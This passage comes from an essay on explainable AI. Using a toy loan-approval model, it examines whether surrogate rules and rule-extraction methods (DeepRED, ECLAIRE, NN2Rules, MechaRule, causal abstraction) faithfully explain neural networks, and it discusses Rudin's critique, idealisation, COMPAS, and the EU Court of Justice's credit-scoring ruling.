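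Knowledge about the system can strengthen these constraints. A lookup table is as plausible as a sum when there are three inputs, but with thirty the table would be enormous, so an analyst who knows that the program is small can rule it out. Testing new inputs also helps, because a network that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on pairs of numbers it had never seen. According to Nanda and colleagues, networks learning modular addition first memorise, then gradually form the rotation mechanism, and finally lose the memorised part. Correct answers on new pairs show that a network does more than memorise, but they don't reveal which general method it uses.

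More detailed outputs can narrow the options further. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm partly by the score of the correct answer. This score should depend on the distance between the two numbers in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock. An analyst could check this without inspecting the network's internals, provided the network returned scores. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found signs of the same dependence in clock-type networks, which casts doubt on this test. Scores can still help narrow the options, however, because two models that agree on every answer may differ in how strongly they favour it.

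Unusual inputs can distinguish the three loan programs, which behave identically on ordinary applicants. Suppose an analyst enters 0.5 for income, with no debt and a permanent job. The weighted sum is 2, so that program approves the loan. The lookup table has no such entry and returns an error. If the ordered tests count only a value of 1 as a high income, they refuse the loan. A programmer could remove these differences by making all three programs reject invalid inputs.

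Errors can be similarly informative. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. They infer that the model used different procedures for different objects. That is plausible, but a single addition procedure could make the same mistake if an earlier step misread one of the numbers.

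Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of Llama's errors shows how easily such inferences can go wrong. The problems Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Without internal measurements, it would be natural to guess that the model fails on problems that fit too few of its patterns. Errors also become rarer as models improve, which leaves less of this evidence. Kumar and colleagues warn that a larger model may stop making mistakes that reveal its internal organisation, even though that organisation is no better.

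### Rival accounts of the same network

Defenders of surrogates can also object that mechanistic explanations have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation single out one account. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could search all its possible circuits.

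There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is. The researchers looked for such steps using two strategies.

The first strategy was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran each part of the network by itself and kept those that still gave every correct answer, which left 85 circuits. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

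They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed, matching the network perfectly in 159 different ways in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

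These totals probably overstate the number of truly different explanations, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single unnecessary connection. The test for circuits is also weak. It measures how often a part of the network gives the same output as the whole, which is fidelity applied inside the network, so it has the same weakness as fidelity does for surrogates. The algorithm-first results are more troubling, because that strategy did intervene on internal activations and still found many answers.

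More recent work suggests that the problem extends to language models, though its severity is unclear. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with few connections in common can closely reproduce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits that performed the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so some apparent rivals may be versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found that its circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

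Researchers have also disagreed about networks trained under the same conditions. McCracken and colleagues describe two teams that trained networks to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. One team concluded that its networks used a generalised form of the clock algorithm, while the other found that its networks sorted the permutations into groups.

Choosing the simplest account does not always resolve such disagreements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two equally simple explanations that are mirror images, so a general preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose either one. The paper argues that anyone who believes a network implements one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control a model, since several explanations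 could work equally well.

None of this supports the claim that a faithful tree matches a model's computation. If the results of internal experiments are sometimes consistent with several mechanisms, outputs alone must be consistent with at least as many, because anyone who can experiment on the internals can also observe the outputs. In the loan model, the decisions for the eight applicants are consistent with both the weighted sum and a program that stores eight answers, but adding 1 to the total distinguishes the two.

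## Can a description of behaviour be an explanation?

A surrogate fitted to a model's answers cannot show which mechanism produced them, but people also ask for explanations that don't involve mechanisms. "The model refused you because you have other debt and no permanent job" answers an applicant's question equally well for all three builds of the loan model. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) nevertheless raises the question of why a surrogate, which is a different model, should count as an explanation of the original. The answer has legal consequences, because European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

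### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". A completely faithful surrogate would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other surrogate is wrong about some cases. One with 90% fidelity gives a wrong explanation a tenth of the time, and people who can't tell when this happens have no reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

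The first half of the dilemma applies to whoever controls the model. A bank could replace its neural network with the three-line rule list and make exactly the same decisions. An applicant or outside auditor can't replace the network and still needs to understand it.

The second half is too strong. The rule "if B and not C, refuse" is never wrong about the loan model, but it covers only two of the eight applicants, so it could not replace the model. Anyone who can query the model can check whether its output for a particular person matches the surrogate's, and discard the explanation if it doesn't. But this check won't reveal a surrogate that gives the right output for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

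Rudin would avoid both problems by using interpretable models from the start. One proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Both proposals depend on such alternatives existing. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, and argues that simple models often perform as well on structured data such as loan records. That claim is much less plausible for translation or image recognition, and no short rule list could do what a language model does.

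### Race in a surrogate for COMPAS

Rudin's main example of a wrong reason concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

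It may seem odd that a surrogate would use race when it already has the inputs that the model uses. The loan model shows how this can happen. Suppose the four high-income applicants belong to two ethnic groups, recorded as G = 1 and G = 0, and an analyst fits a linear equation to the decisions:

| B: other debt | C: permanent job | G: group | Loan model | 0.5 − 0.5B + 0.5C + 0.5G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
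| no | no | 1 | approve | 1 |
| no | yes | 0 | approve | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 | refuse | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1 | approve | 1 |

The equation matches every decision and gives ethnic group (G) as much weight as debt or employment, but the model never receives the applicant's group. The model refuses high-income applicants only when they have debt and also lack a permanent job. An equation that only adds separate effects can't represent that combination. Without G, the best such equation is off by 0.25 on every decision, and G gets its weight because it happens to correlate with these errors. Adding a term for the combination of debt and employment makes G unnecessary. The correlation here is deliberately extreme, but a weaker one could still give the group some weight.

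A defender of ProPublica's approach could argue that the surrogate revealed something important even if COMPAS ignores race. In the table, the model approves everyone in one group and half of the other, so the second group may have a legitimate complaint whatever the cause. Rudin accepts that such findings are useful but would call them "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would help because it fits the true claim that approval rates differ between the groups, without implying the false claim that belonging to the first group adds 0.5 to the score.

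The example is also a stronger objection to surrogates fitted to recorded cases than to those tested on the model. With access to the loan model, an analyst would see that it has no input for ethnic group. Outsiders couldn't inspect COMPAS this way because it is secret. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published the model.

### Surrogates as idealisations

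Scientists often explain things with models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this practice to answer what the paper calls the rationalization objection, which has three premises:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the original model.
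2. It is imperfectly faithful to the original.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two and rejects the third, because good scientific models have the same faults. Vampire bats, for instance, feed other bats that have failed to find blood. Biologists explain how this could have evolved using a model that assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false, but they help to isolate the pattern that bats do better in the long run by returning favours.

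Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood in a model is a useful idealisation rather than a mistake: it makes the model simple enough to understand, it flags factors that make no difference, and it directs attention to a particular causal pattern. These signs are only evidence, and the model also needs ordinary virtues such as predictive accuracy.

Other writers set conditions for the user as well as the model. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, requires a surrogate to fit the black box well enough, come with adequate information about its limitations, and be understandable to its intended users. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, say that users must know where a surrogate is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Engineers, for example, can use Newtonian physics for most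 everyday work because they know that it fails at very large and very small scales. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends surrogates on condition that users remain aware of how the surrogates depart from the truth.

"Approve if A" could meet these conditions for a loan officer who knows that it fails for high-income applicants with other debt and no permanent job. An applicant given the rule without that warning could be badly misled, so Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that surrogates are much use to laypeople. They describe surrogates as a "do it yourself kit" from which experts can build explanations, and recommend giving applicants direct comparisons, such as "if your data had been different in this way, the result would have been different".

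Páez draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with science, arguing that a true causal explanation of an opaque network is impossible and that researchers should therefore aim for the kind of understanding that scientific models provide. The claim that such an explanation is impossible looks weaker now than it did in 2020. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, have since traced much of a language model's arithmetic to particular neurons, though such accounts remain partial.

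Sullivan (2024) objects in *SIDEs* that Fleisher shows only that surrogates aim to be good idealisations, not that they succeed. Physicists can show that the ideal gas law leaves out nothing important at low pressure and high temperature, because adding more accurate terms makes almost no difference to its results. A Dutch pollution model from 2021 had no such justification. It assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The Dutch health institute later removed this simplification because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

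Sullivan proposes several tests to tell the two kinds of case apart. One, called map, requires the surrogate to give the same output as the black box for every input. Another, elimination, requires that removing the features the surrogate treats as irrelevant doesn't change the black box's decision. A third, prob, relaxes either requirement so that it only has to hold with a high enough probability.

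The rule "approve if A; else refuse" fails the map test because it is wrong about one applicant in eight. If removing a feature means letting it take either value, the rule passes the elimination test for the four applicants with a low income, whom the model would refuse whatever their debt or employment. It fails for the four with a high income, because their outcome depends on debt and employment. The rule therefore gives the right decision for 87.5% of applicants but an adequate reason for only 50%.

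Elimination doesn't detect every wrong reason. It tests the features that a surrogate leaves out, so it would not reveal that the linear equation includes ethnic group unnecessarily. The theory of idealisation behind the test also requires the smallest set of features that make a difference, which would exclude ethnic group. Checking either requirement takes new queries to the model, and Sullivan knew of no existing experiment that tested elimination.

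These tests also show why an idealisation needs more than accurate prediction. Ptolemy's epicycles and Newton's mechanics are both false, but Pion-Tonachini and colleagues point out that Newton's theory used few assumptions and remained valid well beyond the phenomena he developed it for. A surrogate that has only matched recorded cases has not yet been shown to hold beyond them, as Newton's theory did.

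### What would happen if an input changed

The philosopher James Woodward argued in 2003 that a causal explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if someone had intervened to change its causes. His account does not require a description of internal parts, so a rule about inputs and outputs can qualify. *The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) likewise defines a rule-based explanation entirely by behaviour, as a simple region of inputs around a given case where the model's output stays the same.

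The three-line rule list implies that the refused applicant with a high income, other debt and no permanent job would be approved without the debt. This is true of the loan model however the bank has programmed it. The applicant therefore learns a cause of the refusal without learning whether the model uses a lookup table or a weighted sum.

Correlated inputs can make such answers wrong. In the population where people are free of debt if and only if they have a permanent job, "approve if A and C" and "approve if A and not B" fit equally well, but they give different answers when someone changes only one thing. All the applicants in this table have a high income:

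| Applicant | Change | Loan model | Approve if A and C | Approve if A and not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, no permanent job | Repays the debt | approve | refuse | approve |
| Debt, no permanent job | Gets a permanent job | approve | approve | refuse |
| No debt, permanent job | Takes on debt | approve | approve | refuse |
| No debt, permanent job | Loses the permanent job | approve | refuse | approve |

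Each rule is wrong about half of these changes. Every change breaks the link between debt and employment and produces a combination not found in the population, so fidelity over that population did not reveal these errors.

A correct answer about the model may not hold in the applicant's life. The loan model would approve the refused applicant if the entry for permanent job changed from "no" to "yes" and the other inputs stayed fixed. In real life, the other inputs often change too. If the only permanent job available pays too little to count as a high income, taking it would lead to another refusal.

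The bank also chooses which change to report. If it mentions only the debt, the permanent job appears irrelevant, and vice versa. Rudin adds that the smallest change may differ from person to person, since repaying a debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another.

Páez objects that changing inputs and watching the outputs is not "genuine counterfactual reasoning", because it produces generalisations with a weak inductive basis, whereas real counterfactual reasoning relies on knowledge of how the model works. This is a good objection when there are many inputs, because an analyst can test only a tiny fraction of cases and needs some reason to extend the results to the rest. It does not apply to the loan model, where eight queries answer every question about changes to the inputs. Páez also says that surrogates provide an understanding of the model as a system of dependent parts.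 But a surrogate fitted to outputs alone can show only how the output depends on the inputs, so Páez overrates surrogates relative to experiments on this point.

### Applicants, auditors and engineers

People ask different questions about the same model. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast a developer who wants to know whether a system works as intended with a person who wants to know how to get a better result next time. The philosopher Carlos Zednik developed this idea in 2021 using three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that suits its task, the algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

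The three builds of the loan model are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. A correct rule list describes what they compute, but it does not explain why that computation suits lending. To explain that, the bank would need evidence that people with other debt and no permanent job are less likely to repay.

| Person | Question | What the three-line rule list provides |
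|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What would have led to approval? | The answer, provided that the list is right about the changed application |
| Auditor | Does the model treat two groups differently? | Predicted approval rates, once the auditor knows who is in each group |
| Engineer | How can the bank stop refusing high-income applicants with debt and no permanent job? | The decision to change, but not the part to change |

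What the engineer has to change depends on how the model is built. In the lookup table, reversing one entry is enough. In the ordered tests, deleting the second test is enough. In the weighted sum, lowering the threshold would also accept a low-income applicant, whereas changing the weight for debt from −1 to 0 fixes the problem without affecting anyone else. An engineer who had only the rule list would not know that this weight existed.

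*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* formalises this idea and extends it to mechanistic explanations. It treats every explanation as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of causal questions, and measures the surrogate's error by how often those answers are wrong. A rule list may be enough to answer every question about changes to the inputs, but questions about changes to a weight require a different surrogate. On this view, it is more useful to ask which questions something can be used to answer correctly than whether it is an explanation.

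One danger is that the company giving the explanation will choose the questions. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a malicious explainer could discourage people from contesting a decision, for example by attributing it to a more acceptable feature. A person's role can determine which facts are relevant, but Fleisher requires the stated reason to be true whatever the audience. A bank that tells applicants their income was too low fails to respect their right to an explanation if something else drove the decision.

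### The Court of Justice on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers have disagreed about what this means, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes readings that range from a limited right to be informed to a full right to an explanation. The regulation explicitly mentions an explanation only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. In 2018, Rudin thought it unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

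The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, even though its assessment had led to the refusal.

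The Court held that the GDPR gives her a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Austrian court may find it enough for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

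The judgment does not discuss surrogates, so their status is a matter of interpretation. The demand for brevity favours them, and a full mechanistic account of a neural network would probably fail it. But a rule that merely matches the model's outputs is hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied". In the population where debt and employment are perfectly correlated, a refused applicant given the rule "approve if A and C" would conclude that debt played no part. The rule would therefore misstate which data the lender had used, despite its perfect fidelity. A surrogate that disagreed with the model about the applicant's case would fail even more clearly, since the Court requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain the result of the actual profiling.

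Surrogates have a more promising role in describing what changes would have led to a different decision. A lender could use one to find a short statement, such as "without your other debt, we would have approved the loan", and then run the model to confirm it. A court could reasonably accept that statement because the lender has checked it against the model that made the decision, rather than relying on the surrogate alone. If the lender claims that the relevant details are trade secrets, it must give them to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Someone other than the lender can then at least check whether the explanation is true.

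*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, for certain high-risk systems, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This wording is less specific about the procedure than the Court's, so a verified rule about inputs may satisfy it more easily, although a rule that names the wrong inputs would still misstate the main elements.

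*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people need more than explanations to contest a decision, and that the GDPR may entitle them to further evidence. A loan applicant may know for certain that they were refused because they lacked a permanent job, but have no way to tell whether people without permanent jobs are less likely to repay.

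## Tying rules to parts inside the network

An analyst who has a network's weights can extract rules from its internal parts. This was easy for the single-unit loan model, where the analyst only had to compare a few sums with a threshold. Hidden layers make it harder. Consider a version of the loan model with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, A − B)

h₂ = max(0, A + C − 1)

Unit h₁ is 1 for applicants with a high income and no other debt, and unit h₂ is 1 for applicants with a high income and a permanent job. Each is 0 for all other applicants. The network approves the loan when h₁ + h₂ is at least 1, which gives the same eight decisions as before.

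### DeepRED

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extends an older method for networks with one hidden layer to networks with several. It runs the training examples through the network and records the activations. It then works backwards, starting with a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. For the loan network, this tree could be "if h₁ > 0.5, approve; else if h₂ > 0.5, approve; else refuse". For each condition in the tree, DeepRED fits another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds. It repeats this down to the inputs and then merges the rules.

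The second approval rule in the loan tree requires h₁ ≤ 0.5 and h₂ > 0.5. The first condition holds in two cases, "not A" and "A and B", and the second holds in one, "A and C". Merging the conditions therefore produces two candidate rules. One requires income to be both high and not high, so DeepRED deletes it. The other is "if A and B and C, approve". This rule and "if A and not B, approve", which comes from the first branch of the tree, together describe the network perfectly.

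Merging also makes the method scale poorly. Suppose a rule has five conditions on hidden units, and four rules describe each condition in terms of the layer below. The merged set can then contain 4⁵ = 1,024 rules. If each of the four rules has three conditions, a merged rule can have fifteen, and merging at the next layer can turn it into 4¹⁵ rules, or more than a billion. Deleting contradictions and repeated conditions helps, but 65 of Zilke and colleagues' 141 runs still failed, mostly because they ran out of memory. Their largest network had 70 hidden units.

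Access to the hidden layers can help a lot when the task suits it. Zilke and colleagues built a network by hand to compute whether an odd number of eight yes/no inputs are true, a task called parity. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that were right about the other 106. A tree fitted to the network's outputs never did better than chance. Parity is hard to learn from outputs because changing any single input reverses the result, but the network's layers break the problem into small steps, and even a modest sample contains every case of each step.

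DeepRED's final rules do not show the network's intermediate steps. A complete list for parity needs 128 rules with eight conditions each, and a reader would not learn from it that the network works in stages. The intermediate rules, which connect one layer to the next, are the mechanistic part of DeepRED's output, but DeepRED removes them when it merges them into the final rules.

DeepRED does not guarantee faithful rules, because it fits each tree to a sample and the trees' mistakes carry over into the merged rules. On an artificial problem that a simple tree could describe, fitting a tree directly to the network's outputs gave shorter and more faithful rules than DeepRED did.

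### ECLAIRE and NN2Rules

ECLAIRE, the algorithm introduced in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021), avoids the explosion by replacing whole rules instead of single conditions. It first fits rules that predict the network's output directly from each hidden layer. For each of these rules, it labels every example by whether all the rule's conditions hold, then fits new rules that predict those labels from the inputs. In the loan network, "h₁ ≤ 0.5 and h₂ > 0.5" holds for one applicant, so ECLAIRE finds "if A and B and C, approve" without generating any contradictory candidates. The resulting rules vote on each input.

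With the tree learner C5.0, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of examples and m the size of the widest layer. This bound does not guarantee fidelity. The table compares ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED and with C5.0 fitted to the network's answers alone. Each cell gives the fidelity and the average number of rules.

| Task | Answers alone | ECLAIRE | DeepRED |
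|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among ten | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) | 88.1% (9,150) |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 93.0% (22) | 94.7% (48) | 92.3% (4,141) |
| Breast cancer, histological subtype | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (599) |
| Particle physics, MAGIC data | 85.4% (58) | 87.4% (396) | 81.0% (5,143) |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE data | 94.1% (151) | 94.6% (1,485) | 86.4% (263) |
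| Letter recognition | 60.3% (468) | 55.7% (1,219) | 4.1% (16,203) |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED, but its advantage over black-box extraction is large only for XOR, a task chosen because it is hard for decision trees. On the medical and physics data, using the hidden layers raises fidelity by at most two percentage points and produces two to ten times as many rules. On letter recognition, using them makes the result worse. ECLAIRE also processes each layer separately, without using their order, so its rules don't describe how one layer affects the next.

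*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does guarantee fidelity, meaning that its final list of rules agrees with the network on every possible input. It applies to networks whose inputs are categories and whose hidden units have the form max(0, …), as in the loan network. Such a unit follows a simple formula under some conditions and is 0 under all others. For example, h₂ equals A + C − 1 when A and C both hold. Working forwards from the inputs, NN2Rules stores each unit as a list of conditions with their formulas, adds up the formulas for the next layer, and works out when the total exceeds that layer's threshold.

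To merge conditions quickly, NN2Rules processes the inputs in a fixed order and never skips one. The unit h₂ doesn't depend on debt (B), but a rule for it must include B before it can include C, so "A and C" becomes two rules, "A and B and C" and "A and not B and C". The loan network ends up with three approval rules, which are exact, but each has three conditions and just repeats one approved row of the table.

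Larger examples have the same problem. A network with only nine hidden units that predicted income produced 12,802 rules for the positive output. Lal and Mithal kept only the 553 rules that applied to at least one training example, and these matched the network on 99.2% of test cases. But pruning is risky if the goal is to study the network's mistakes. On data about nursery admissions, the pruned rules matched the network on 98.5% of test cases but on only 53.1% of those the network got wrong. A tree fitted to the network's answers matched 87.5% of those errors.

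Reading rules from the weights improves the evidence for them, but a rule from inputs to outputs still doesn't name any internal part.

### How MechaRule works

MechaRule, a method that Sovrano and colleagues developed for language models, keeps each rule connected to a part of the network. It looks for single activations whose removal changes the model's answers and fits a rule that predicts when this happens, without trying to translate the whole network into rules.

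The activations come from the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Part of each layer is a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). MechaRule ablates individual coordinates of the list that an MLP adds to the stream. Its search has four stages:

1. A language model compares the prompts that the audited model gets right and wrong, and proposes yes/no features, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". RuleSHAP combines these and some hand-written features into rules that separate successes from failures.
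2. An attribution method estimates each activation's influence from gradients, which is much cheaper than ablation, and produces a shortlist.
3. MechaRule replaces whole groups of activations with their averages and measures how many answers flip between right and wrong. It drops a group if it can be fairly confident that fewer than 20% flip, both where the rule applies and where it doesn't. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and tests both halves, until single activations remain.
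4. For each remaining activation, RuleSHAP fits a new rule that predicts which answers flip when MechaRule ablates that activation alone.

The second stage can retain every MLP output coordinate in a model, as it did for arithmetic in the smaller of two Qwen2 models (28 layers of 1,536, or 43,008 coordinates).

The third stage saves time when a few activations dominate. In an early layer of the larger Qwen2 model, ablating a group of 475 activations reduced accuracy on problems the model had previously solved to about 1%. Ablating one half of the group had a similar effect, while ablating the other half left accuracy above 80%. Further splits led to a single activation whose ablation alone reduced accuracy to 3% or less. The search works less well if the effect of ablating one activation disappears when others are ablated with it, because MechaRule may then drop the whole group.

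MechaRule's final rules describe when the network depends on a part, which can differ from when the part is active or what it computes. In the loan network, both hidden units average 0.25 over the eight applicants. Ablating h₁ by setting it to this average changes only one decision, the approval of the applicant with a high income, no debt and no permanent job. The rule for h₁ is therefore "A and not B and not C". But h₁ is also active for the applicant with a high income, no debt and a permanent job. Ablating h₁ doesn't change that applicant's approval, because h₂ is active too. Ablating h₂ alone doesn't change it either, but ablating both units does.

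### Arithmetic and language inference

Sovrano and colleagues tested three models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 299. They counted a rule as good if its predictions had a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual flips and it applied to at least 0.5% of the relevant cases.

| Model | Problems solved | Activations found | Good rules, unseen cases | Good rules, all cases |
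|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |
| Total | | 485 | 241 | 275 |

About half the activations therefore had rules that held up on unseen cases. This is encouraging, but the total hides large differences between models. Almost two-thirds of the activations came from GPT-J, which could barely do the task. For Qwen2-7B, far more rules passed on unseen cases than on all cases. One would expect the opposite, since the rules in the last column were selected and scored on the same data, so the figure of 114 deserves some caution.

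For every problem a model had solved, at least one of the ablations made the answer wrong. For 72.8% of Qwen2-7B's errors, at least one ablation corrected the answer. MechaRule could repair all of these errors only if someone knew in advance which of the 135 activations to ablate for each problem. A rule that depends only on the prompt could in principle determine this.

The second test used HANS, a set of language-inference problems designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "the judge near the lawyer slept" contains the words "the lawyer slept" but does not imply that the lawyer slept. MechaRule found rules that worked well on unseen cases for 23 activations in Qwen2-7B and 24 in Qwen2-1.5B. Qwen2-7B answered 61.5% of the problems correctly, Qwen2-1.5B answered 32.3%, and GPT-J answered none. In the arithmetic test, the researchers had ablated activations only while the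 model wrote its answer. This found nothing reliable on HANS, so they also ablated activations while the model read the prompt. The parts that matter for language inference may affect the answer mainly during reading.

### Controls, missed activations and limits

To check whether the initial rules were useful, Sovrano and colleagues repeated the search with other ways of dividing the prompts. The counts below combine arithmetic with the study's other main task and exclude HANS.

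| How the prompts were divided | Activations with any rule | Good rules, unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 1,486 | 399 |
| Clusters of similar internal states, without rules | 1,211 | 342 |
| False rules, learned from shuffled labels | 242 | 124 |

False rules did much worse, so a sensible division matters. But clustering achieved 86% of the result without any rules. Learned rules mainly helped MechaRule find more activations, since the share was about the same with good rules (27%) as with clustering (28%). The surrogate rules from the first stage are therefore a useful but not essential starting point for the search.

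In some settings, the researchers also ablated every shortlisted activation one at a time to see what the group search had missed. The group search found 66.0% of the activations that flipped at least 20% of answers, and 97.0% of those that flipped at least half, with about 2% as many ablations. In arithmetic, it found 456 of the 596 activations whose removal made right answers wrong, but only 24 of the 207 whose removal made wrong answers right, so someone using it to look for the causes of a model's errors would miss most of them.

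Attribution and ablation also located the important parts in different layers. Of the 50 coordinates in Qwen2-7B with the highest attribution scores for arithmetic, 37 were in the last layer and none were in the two early layers where ablation had its strongest effects. Those two layers contained 42 of the 50 coordinates that mattered most under ablation. Sovrano and colleagues explain that attribution gives high scores to parts that act directly on the answer, while ablation identifies parts that the model can't do without. A strong ablation effect therefore doesn't show that the early layers do the arithmetic, since their activations may carry information that later layers need to do it.

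The results also depend on the replacement value. In Qwen2-7B, the researchers found rules for 135 activations when they replaced each activation with the average for its position in the answer, but for only 50 when they used the observed value closest to its average. They acknowledge that any such replacement is artificial and can have side effects elsewhere in the network.

Ablation provides evidence that an activation is necessary for a behaviour, but does not show that it is sufficient or that it is the only part that matters. A good rule is evidence of an interpretable trigger, but it does not prove that the model uses that rule internally.

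### Rules for attention

MechaRule does not cover attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier words. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derive rules for attention from the weights of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They work with features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to describe each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary.

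For an output feature u of an attention component, they calculate two scores:

attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

value score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here, d_q and d_k are the directions that represent a feature of the current word and a feature of an earlier word, and the W's are the component's weight matrices. The first score measures how strongly q makes the component attend to k, and the second measures how much k then activates u. If both scores are positive, they give a "skip-gram" rule. For example, one feature is active when "then" follows an earlier "If".

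If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the earlier word suppresses the feature. The paper's example is a feature that predicts "English" after a Canadian city and "speaks", unless the city is Montreal. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and none of those texts would mention Montreal. Rules derived from the weights can therefore reveal exceptions that this method misses. When some words support a feature and others suppress it, the result can depend on which kind is more frequent, and a rule based only on whether certain words are present will then fail.

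About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less closely. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most with texts that didn't activate it at all. Friedman and colleagues' rules predict when a feature is active, whereas MechaRule's predict when removing an activation changes the answer. A researcher could apply both methods to the same part of a network, and the loan network's h₁ shows why the resulting rules might differ.

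### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a stricter test of whether a network follows a set of rules. The analyst writes the rules as a program with intermediate variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. The analyst then runs the network on one input while copying in one part's state from another input, and makes the same swap in the program. If the program describes the mechanism, the two outputs should agree for every pair of inputs and every variable.

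This goes beyond fidelity, as two programs for the loan model show. Both have 100% fidelity, but they compute different intermediate values. The first computes X = "A and not B" and Y = "A and C", and approves if either is true. The second, the three-line rule list, computes U = "not A" and V = "B and not C", and refuses if either is true.

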